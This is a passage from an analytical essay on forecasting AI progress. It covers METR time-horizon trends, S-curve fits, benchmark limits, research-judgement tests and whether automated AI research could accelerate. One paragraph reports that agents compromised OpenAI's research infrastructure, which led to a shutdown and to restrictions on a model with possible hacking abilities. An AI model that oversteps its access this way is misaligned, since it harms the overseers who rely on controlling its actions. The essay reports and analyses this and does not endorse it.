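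| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.4 |

The first two rows make the earlier pause look worse than it was. GPT-4o was cheaper than GPT-4, not larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, set records in June and October 2024, so horizons had begun to rise before reasoning models took the lead.

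### How long could reinforcement learning keep catching up?

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning. Raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions. This was catch-up growth that could last only until spending on reinforcement learning matched spending on the rest of the training run.

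OpenAI said that o3, released about four months after the full version of o1, took ten times as much training compute as o1. This table shows when such growth must end, assuming that the budget of a leading run grows fourfold a year and that reinforcement learning began at some small share of it in September 2024. The times come from the formula used earlier to date the limit on a developer's share of the world's chips.

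| Starting share | Time per tenfold increase | Months until it equals the budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 months | 10 | July 2025 |
| 0.1% | 4 months | 15 | December 2025 |
| 1% | 6 months | 17 | February 2026 |
| 0.1% | 6 months | 26 | November 2026 |
| 1% | 12 months | 60 | September 2029 |

Most forecasts made in 2025 fell in the middle of this range. Epoch AI wrote that May that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match that of the largest training runs within about a year and then grow only as fast as they did. xAI was the first developer to reach that point, and it did so sooner, announcing in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. METR put Grok 4's time horizon at 109 minutes on its original tasks, only 16 per cent above the 94 minutes of o3, which OpenAI had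 released three months before.

By early 2026 there was a reasonable case that the period of fast progress was ending. Pretraining had produced disappointing results, and at least one developer had used up most of the easy growth in the reasoning training that replaced it.

### Ability as a product of two S-curves

Ge and colleagues put that case into a formula in February 2026. They write a model's time horizon H as

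H = c × B × (1 + d × R)

B is the base ability from pretraining, and R is the ability that reasoning training adds. Each rises from 0 to 1 over time along its own S-curve. The constants c and d are fitted to the data, and R is 0 for a model that does not reason. Base and reasoning ability multiply because reasoning training needs a good base model.

Because the bracket adds 1 to d × R, growth in R has little effect on the total while d × R is much smaller than 1. Suppose d × R grows tenfold at each step, from 0.01 to 0.1, 1 and 10. The bracket goes from 1.01 to 1.1, 2 and 11, so it grows by 9 per cent, then 82 per cent, then 450 per cent. An observer would see a sudden acceleration, although R grew at the same rate throughout.

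Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler product, of k identical S-curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the standard logistic curve, x is time, and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between midpoints. Before the first curve starts to bend, f grows like e^(kx). After the last midpoint it is nearly flat, somewhere between a quarter and 1. In between, it stays close to

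exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress up to the last midpoint, with a base that shrinks along the way. A product grows at the sum of its factors' growth rates, and each factor's rate falls from 1 to 0 as it passes its midpoint. If two curves have midpoints far apart, the combined rate is 2 at first, 1.5 at the first midpoint, 1 halfway between the midpoints and 0.5 at the second. The doubling time would therefore double before the second curve had noticeably bent.

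Identical S-curves therefore don't hide a slowdown very well. The new component has to grow faster than the old one did to keep the total growing at the old pace, and faster still to speed the total up. Catch-up growth can be that fast for a while, and the fitted formula allows it because R has its own steepness.

### What fifteen models could show

Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's results for the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The estimated midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve agrees with METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They presented this curve as a plausible alternative to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and accepted that exponential growth might well continue.

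Little data supports either midpoint. The last model on the list without reasoning training is the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, a month before the supposed midpoint of base ability. Every later model combines pretraining with reasoning training, so the bend depends on how the formula divides those models' ability between B and R. The list has at most seven reasoning models, released over 14 months, and the midpoint for reasoning falls half a year after the last of them.

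The comparison of errors is also weak, because Ge and colleagues measured each curve's error on the same data they used to fit it, and their two-curve formula has more adjustable constants than METR's exponential.

| Curve | Mean squared error (minutes squared) |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 |

Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. A 10% miss on Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while a large percentage miss on GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds adds almost nothing. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where the same percentage miss counts equally for every model, so the exponential was bound to look poor when judged by squared error in minutes.

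Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve, with its midpoint on 6 June 2025. They don't report its ceiling, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so METR's data give a good estimate. A straight line between o3's 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4's 109 minutes in July gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours.

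An S-curve with that midpoint and ceiling, made steep enough to pass through Codex-Max, also gives 55 minutes at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 134 minutes at the release of GPT-5. METR measured 56 and 138 minutes. So the estimate is probably close to the curve that Ge and colleagues drew. This S-curve fits 2025 very well but fits the six years before it poorly. It puts GPT-4 at about 4 seconds, where METR measured 5.4 minutes, and GPT-2 at about a millionth of a second.

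### The ceiling had already gone

METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That was seven weeks before the date on the preprint, and the horizon was 40 per cent above the single S-curve's ceiling. This measurement couldn't settle the matter alone, because its range, 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its range, 5 hours, was above the ceiling.

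In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, about eight times the ceiling.

The two-curve formula also sets a limit, though it is harder to refute because its last bend was not due until June 2026. R is one half at that bend, the midpoint of its curve, so the bracket can at most double afterwards. B had already passed its own midpoint, so it can at most double too. The horizon could therefore rise less than fourfold after June 2026, and little more than twofold if pretraining was as far along its curve as it is in the formula. Extending METR's old trend, a doubling every seven months, from Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives almost six hours for June 2026. That puts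 the final ceiling between 12 and 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached the bottom of that range four months before June 2026, and November's models are above the top.

The horizons of 12 hours in February and 27 hours in November come from different sets of tasks, so they are hard to compare. Together they would imply a doubling time of about eight months, which is the slowdown that Ge and colleagues expected. But changing the tasks can shift the estimates substantially. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The 3.6-month doubling time deserves more weight because a doubling time depends on measuring successive models on comparable tasks.

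The result refutes the ceiling predicted by the single S-curve, and very probably the date of the second bend. It does not refute the idea that total ability is a product of components, and that one can flatten while growth in another hides it. Ge and colleagues say that growth would end unless new breakthroughs arrive, so supporters of the idea can add a third S-curve whenever total ability doesn't slow as the second predicts. That makes the idea hard to refute and useless for predicting when growth will slow.

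There is a candidate for the third curve. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's study, Anthropic's models have been improving since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing part of the research. Outsiders can't check this closely. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

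### How far to trust the trend

The test above relies on METR's doubling times, so their weaknesses matter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made the first estimate in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a range of 166 to 240. Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If a set of tasks happens to be easy for models, it raises every model's horizon together, so it distorts the doubling time much less than the horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues already saw signs of a faster pace, since o3's horizon was well above the long-run trend.

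*Time Horizon 1.1* then shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The choice of tasks can evidently change the doubling time by about a fifth. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

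ErnestScribbler's re-analysis found the doubling time robust, though counting the people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The re-analysis didn't test one possible bias because the data weren't available. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, which would make recent horizons too low and the true trend steeper than the published one.

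*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, whereas METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

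The best models were crossing that flat stretch in 2023 and 2024. If horizons are easy to lengthen there, pretraining may have achieved less in those years than the chart suggests. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, those estimates almost exactly reproduce METR's original chart. Their study changes how to interpret horizons in that range, but not the finding that ability rose steadily.

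Even a reliable record doesn't show that growth is exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of data up to GPT-5.2, found that four kinds of curve fitted equally well, including one that levels off. It estimates that models will be able to do tasks that would take a person 125 years by 2031 to 2033 if growth stays exponential, or by 2028 to 2032 if it speeds up. As with the early part of any S-curve, only results from new models can show which curve is right.

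The horizons also don't cover all kinds of work. In January METR (2026) reported that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

### Separating the two kinds of progress

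We can't tell from the total whether pretraining slowed, but some measurements come closer to isolating it. In its study of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. On three of the measures, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

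That supports Ge and colleagues in treating reasoning as a separate component. It is weaker evidence on whether progress from pretraining slowed, because nearly all the curves that Epoch AI tried could only show steady or accelerating progress, and few developers released leading models without reasoning after 2024. The components are also hard to separate cleanly, since developers began to use more compute per answer in the same months as they expanded reinforcement learning.

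The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests how well models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration in its scores, and a single straight line fitted them best. Reinforcement learning has not concentrated on tasks like these, so the scores may be closer to the underlying pace of general improvement. They kept rising steadily, whereas a stall in pretraining in late 2024 should have flattened them unless reasoning training happened to make up the difference. But there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed.

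Another approach is to test models without letting them write out their reasoning. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, asked models to immediately answer competition mathematics problems and calculated their time horizons using METR's method. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every nine months. A language model estimated how long the problems take humans, so a doubling time of a year is also plausible.

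Before reasoning models, METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt's figures suggest that ability without written reasoning has since grown somewhat more slowly, but they show no plateau. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it fits a real and fairly mild slowdown in pretraining.

METR's horizons grow about tenfold a year, whereas doubling every nine to twelve months would multiply them by only 2 to 2.5. If the components of this growth multiply, as Ge and colleagues assume, then reasoning and everything that came with it contributes a factor of four or five each year. If that contribution stopped growing, horizons would double only every nine to twelve months, longer than the eight months that would mark a clear slowdown.

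According to most of the 2025 forecasts, reinforcement learning should have finished catching up by now, but the expected slowdown has not come. Developers may have started from a smaller share of compute than the forecasts assumed, or gotten more out of each operation. Reasoning training may also work better on larger pretrained models, in which case a test that forbids written reasoning underestimates pretraining's contribution.

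## Do benchmark trends hide what cannot be scored automatically?

METR can measure time horizons because a program decides whether each attempt at a task succeeded, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be checked the same way. Models therefore practise most on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Scores on a benchmark built from such tasks can rise steeply while abilities that no program can score improve much more slowly.

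This selection effect appears even within programming. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than paid work because they are self-contained and come with precise instructions. It later found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their output as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

Weak judgement might not matter for a long time. Suppose a research team can think up and vet 20 worthwhile experiments a month but has time to run only 5. If AI doubles the speed of running them, the team can run 10, and a second doubling brings that to 20. After a third, the team could run 40 but would still have only 20 worth running. A benchmark for the speed of running experiments would show three doublings, although the team's output stopped rising after the second.

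### Results for tasks with and without a checkable answer

For METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on much longer tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks that people had to score.

| Task | How METR scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, largely software | Checkable answers | Best public models succeed half the time at up to 27 human hours |
| Coding and optimisation | Comparison with skilled people | Models usually match or beat them |
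| Designing an evaluation that METR could use | Ratings by METR's staff | Staff found no design useful |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Comparison with people | Models do worse |

METR (2026) had already used both kinds of task in September to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which is scored by time. The other was a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Evaluation design has no such time or ratings to score against, because researchers learn whether an evaluation is good mostly by trying to use it.

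METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, but limited that judgment to "verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on the Speedrun and information from Anthropic. On the same evidence, it thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

Judgement is improving, though. A year ago METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and according to Newsroom America it now rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But two verbal ratings don't establish a trend or give a doubling time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes progress on them hard to predict. Forecasters can therefore estimate how fast AI is improving at work that can be scored automatically, but for other work they can tell only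 that it is improving.

### Can models pick the better research idea?

TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) published on Anthropic's alignment blog, tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time. The estimate for humans was 77 per cent, which is a fairer target than 100 because experts disagree with one another. Guessing would score 50, so the best model covered 10 of the 27 points between guessing and human judgement.

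In November Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found two newer models near chance and one below it. The test has only 92 pairs, which is too few to establish the apparent decline. A model that guesses will score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 times in 100, so TASTE cannot rank these models or show a trend among them. It can show that they do worse than people, because a model with human-level agreement would very rarely score as low as 60 per cent.

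Most tests of research judgement are recent. *rTaste* (2026), which evaluates judgement at the early stage of a project, cites several others from the same year. None of them has a record like METR's time-horizon estimates, which cover models going back to 2019.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a much larger sample. AI agents searched the papers of four research areas, including code generation and automated research, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The benchmark scores the proposals as a group by how closely they match what human researchers in each area chose to do. The agents fell well short, more because they failed to turn the directions people were working on into the concrete approaches people went on to pursue than because they missed the directions themselves. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation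 and furthest behind on expected success.

Both tests treat human opinion as the right answer, so a model whose ideas were better than the experts' would lose marks. The blind review makes it less likely that the models had better ideas, since the ideas that no human paper shared did worst. But the reviewers were estimating which projects would succeed, and they may have misjudged unfamiliar ideas.

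### Freelance work improved quickly without an automatic score

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 per cent for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

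That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, on work much messier than METR's tasks, though the score can now rise at most another 2.4-fold. The rise counts against the idea that AI improves only on work that a program can score. One likely reason for the difference from TASTE is that a freelance project comes with a brief. The client has already decided what is worth making, whereas in research that decision is part of the judgement required.

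Not all checkable tasks are easy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding for inference. Code is easier to test than a research plan, so something besides verifiability must explain the difference. Perhaps the inference code depends on a large system that the agents don't know well.

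Epoch AI also tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its overall index of ability. A pass mark like this is a poor measure of how fast models are improving, because they can improve for years before the first one passes.

### How large is the gap between benchmarks and real work?

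Forecasters often use METR's horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do most research by itself. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Naam set out to test such forecasts against data OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI.

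Naam compared time horizons at 80 per cent success instead of the usual 50. On real work, these were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam then estimated benchmark horizons for the same models by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. This gave roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-work figure, and 6 hours for Google, 41 times its real-work figure. By Faisal's account of Naam's figures, the gap has about tripled since June.

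The size of the gap depends on the success rate. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which implies a time horizon of roughly two hours at 50 per cent success. The best public models METR tested reached up to 27 hours at the same success rate, about 13 times as long.

The first of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. A rough check suggests that this matters little. METR's 80 per cent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was just over an hour. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have passed five hours by October. Using that figure instead of ECI still leaves gaps of about 20 times for OpenAI and 35 times for Google.

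Alternatively, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Fable 5.2 leads on the Remote Labor Index, which gives this some support, but it also failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable figures, and until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it is far ahead.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger than it looks. Staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, whereas METR removes faulty tasks when it finds them. METR's formula for the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

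chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is 71 minutes, close to METR's result for Opus 4.6. The table shows what happens to the same model if some share of tasks of every length is impossible.

| Impossible tasks | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
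|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 71 minutes |
| 5% | 10.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 10% | 8.3 hours | 23 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 5.1 hours | Never reaches 80% |

If 15 per cent of the tasks at OpenAI and Google were impossible, that alone would explain a tenfold gap at 80 per cent success. At 50 per cent, it would explain less than a twofold gap, so most of the 13-fold difference would remain. The comparison at 50 per cent is therefore safer, and it still shows that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do with the work people give them.

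Some of the remaining gap may come from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need half an hour. If the companies timed their own staff, they would record a shorter length than METR for the same task.

People also delegate harder tasks as models improve, which could explain why the gap is growing. Suppose that in June an agent is given only routine one-hour tasks and completes 6 in 10. By October, half of its tasks are difficult, and it completes 8 in 10 of the routine ones and 4 in 10 of the difficult ones. Its overall success rate is still 6 in 10, even though it has improved. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more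 often.

In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate could therefore change a lot if users assigned different tasks from this range, even if the model stayed the same. This makes internal horizons a poor measure of how fast models improve. They are better evidence of how much work remains, because the difficult tasks people now delegate are the ones that used to need a person.

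### When a test suite runs out of long tasks

METR's own task suite had too few long tasks, but a lack of 20-hour tasks made no difference to the measurements while models struggled with one-hour tasks. In January METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. According to a METR technical note, no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours.

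Such a suite can produce a false plateau. Models with true horizons of 60 and 600 hours would both pass nearly everything in it, so nobody could tell them apart. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By August it had published no further horizons, and it listed Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a horizon estimate. METR says its capacity is limited and it skips some releases, but anyone judging progress by the chart would have seen the line stop.

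The shortage of long tasks can also hide a real slowdown, because the few in the suite have so much influence. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15 per cent of the suite, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7.2. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of optimisation tasks, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 is particularly good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

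Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about five hours. The step from there to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of two months with the public tasks included and nearly five months without them. Improvement at optimisation alone could have kept the chart rising even if progress on everything else had slowed.

Short tasks can also distort the estimated time horizon. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better performance, the 50 per cent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve fall more gently, so it crosses 50 per cent later.

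Uncertainty about human times probably also inflates the newest horizons. METR estimates that 80 per cent of timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Tasks whose length was overestimated are overrepresented among those that appear longest. Correcting for this might cut the best models' 50 per cent horizons by around 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 per cent. Most other reasonable changes METR tried also lowered the recent figures, but usually kept them within the published ranges.

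These distortions can mislead a careful forecaster. In March, Planned Obsolescence found the original forecast much too conservative. That forecast had a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, not far from November's 27 hours on the new suite. This doesn't prove the original forecast was right, but the result for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence against it.

METR can relieve the shortage by writing longer tasks, but the cost rises with task length. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons grew tenfold a year, the suite would need 320-hour tasks a year later to keep pace. Timing those would cost ten times as much, and each attempt would take a specialist eight working weeks. METR already relies mostly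 on estimated human times for its new suite.

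## If AI automates AI research, which limits would appear?

AI is speeding up some parts of AI research much sooner than others, since agents write code well but often judge research ideas poorly. Amdahl's law shows how such uneven progress affects the speed of the whole job. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only to the extent that its work can be divided among them. The same arithmetic applies to any job whose steps follow one another.

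Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 of those days' work 100 times faster. The 90 days shrink to 0.9, the other 10 stay as they were, and the project takes 10.9 days, which makes it about 9 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the original time by a factor s,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If p is 90 per cent, the project can never become more than 10 times faster, however good the AI is.

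| AI's speed on its part | Days for AI's part | Days for the rest | Speed-up of the project | Share of time spent on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 90 | 10 | 1.0× | 10% |
| 2× | 45 | 10 | 1.8× | 18% |
| 10× | 9 | 10 | 5.3× | 53% |
| 100× | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2× | 92% |
| 1,000× | 0.09 | 10 | 9.9× | 99% |

While AI's part of a project is slow, speeding up the rest saves little time. If AI's part takes 90 days of a 100-day project, doubling the speed of the other work saves only 5 days, so few managers would try it. Once AI's part is 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, and the same improvement saves 5 of them.

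Early results also give little idea of how much of the work AI can't speed up. If AI couldn't speed up 2 of the 100 days, doubling the speed of everything else would cut the project to 51 days. If it couldn't speed up 10, the project would take 55 days. That difference would be hard to detect, because research projects vary in length by far more than four days. With a hundredfold speed-up, the two projects would take 3 days and 10.9 days.

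A lab could find the remainder by recording how its researchers spend their time, whereas the barley farmer could not do this with only a list of yields. But that record describes current conditions. If AI produces ten times as many results, someone has to judge ten times as many, and the 10 days will increase.

The law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of whatever becomes faster, which may let them do less of what is still slow. For example, a lab with plenty of AI labour might design its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them.

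### What the remaining tenth might contain

OpenAI's September report sorts research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, its researchers used agents mostly to write code. By August, they also relied on them for technical help and for monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. Choosing problems is therefore a strong candidate for the work that would remain after AI automates the rest, and tests of research judgement also support this.

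Compute for experiments is another possible limit, and OpenAI thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. Evaluation may also take longer, because a model that can do a week's work takes more effort to test than one that can do an hour's.

Long training runs are hard to shorten. By 2025 the final run for a leading model seemed to take about two months. If a new model takes eight months from start to finish, automating everything except that run would make development four times faster at most. Developers can partly get around this limit by overlapping projects and getting more out of each run.

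A safety check can hold back a lab's best model while the lab keeps its chips in use on other models. Safety checks interrupted OpenAI's work this summer. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent, but a 17 per cent rise for other models made up for about 85 per cent of the fall.

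### Can better thinking replace experiments?

If AI multiplies the supply of research labour while the number of chips stays the same, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. The table uses the CES formula with equal weights for labour and compute.

| Elasticity | Research output with 10× the labour | With 100× the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
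| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | None |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | None |
| 0.89 | 2.9× | 7.3× | About 325× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

An elasticity below 1 always means a ceiling, but just below 1 the ceiling is too far away to matter for many years.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI labs, to find out whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

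Their method relies on firms trying to keep costs down. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of compute, a firm will use more compute per researcher, and the size of the shift shows how easily compute replaces people:

ln(research compute / researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

This version gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When researchers' wages were 1 per cent higher relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher was about 2.6 per cent higher.

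Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the lab's best models. When those models double in size, the lab needs twice the compute to run the same number of experiments. This adds a term for training compute to the equation:

ln(research compute / researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

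Both versions start from the same history, in which pay rose, the price of an arithmetic operation fell steeply, and labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The first version uses the price per operation. Labs spent a larger share on compute even as it became cheaper, which implies that they were substituting it for labor. The second version uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. With that price, the same growth in compute's share implies that compute is hard to replace with labor. The choice between the two results depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

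The data cannot settle that, because nobody outside the labs knew how much compute went into research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a lab could run never changed. Training compute then appears on both sides of the second equation, and rearranging it shows that the estimate of σ depends only on headcount. It measures whether a firm had fewer staff when relative wages were higher, for a given amount of training compute. Firms had about the same number of staff either way, so σ came out near zero. That result doesn't show how many experiments anyone ran, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate could be badly wrong.

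The higher estimate also has problems. Adding training compute to the first equation changed σ, which should not have happened if that equation were right. Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ for compute | σ for full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
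| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute costs | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay used to predict each firm's wages | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with values below 1. The data are rough too, because headcounts include sales and operations staff, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each firm is partly guesswork. Pay, computing power and model size also rose together, and 27 observations are too few to separate their effects. These estimates are therefore weak evidence about whether experiments will become the bottleneck.

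### More automated researchers or better ones

Research labour also varies in kind. Most models of AI research add up labour in a single unit, which implies that enough first-year students could outdo a brilliant researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops that assumption and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks, so a gain in efficiency is like hiring more automated researchers.

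Efficiency alone runs into the tasks that only people can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited automated labour, research output can rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. At σ = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's ceiling, so automating 90 per cent of the tasks gives a factor of 10. At 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's calculations, it gives a factor of about 370. Some freedom to shift effort between tasks thus raises the ceiling a great deal.

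Making AI more capable can't keep speeding up research by itself when computing power is fixed. Suppose a lab's chips can do the work of three researchers for every human on its staff. Once AI can do three-quarters of the tasks, each human and their share of the chips together do the work of four researchers. Teaching AI the remaining tasks would not increase the lab's output, because it would only spread the same chips over more tasks.

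Progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people only if two conditions hold:

- Each doubling of all the research done so far must more than double the automated labour that the chips supply.
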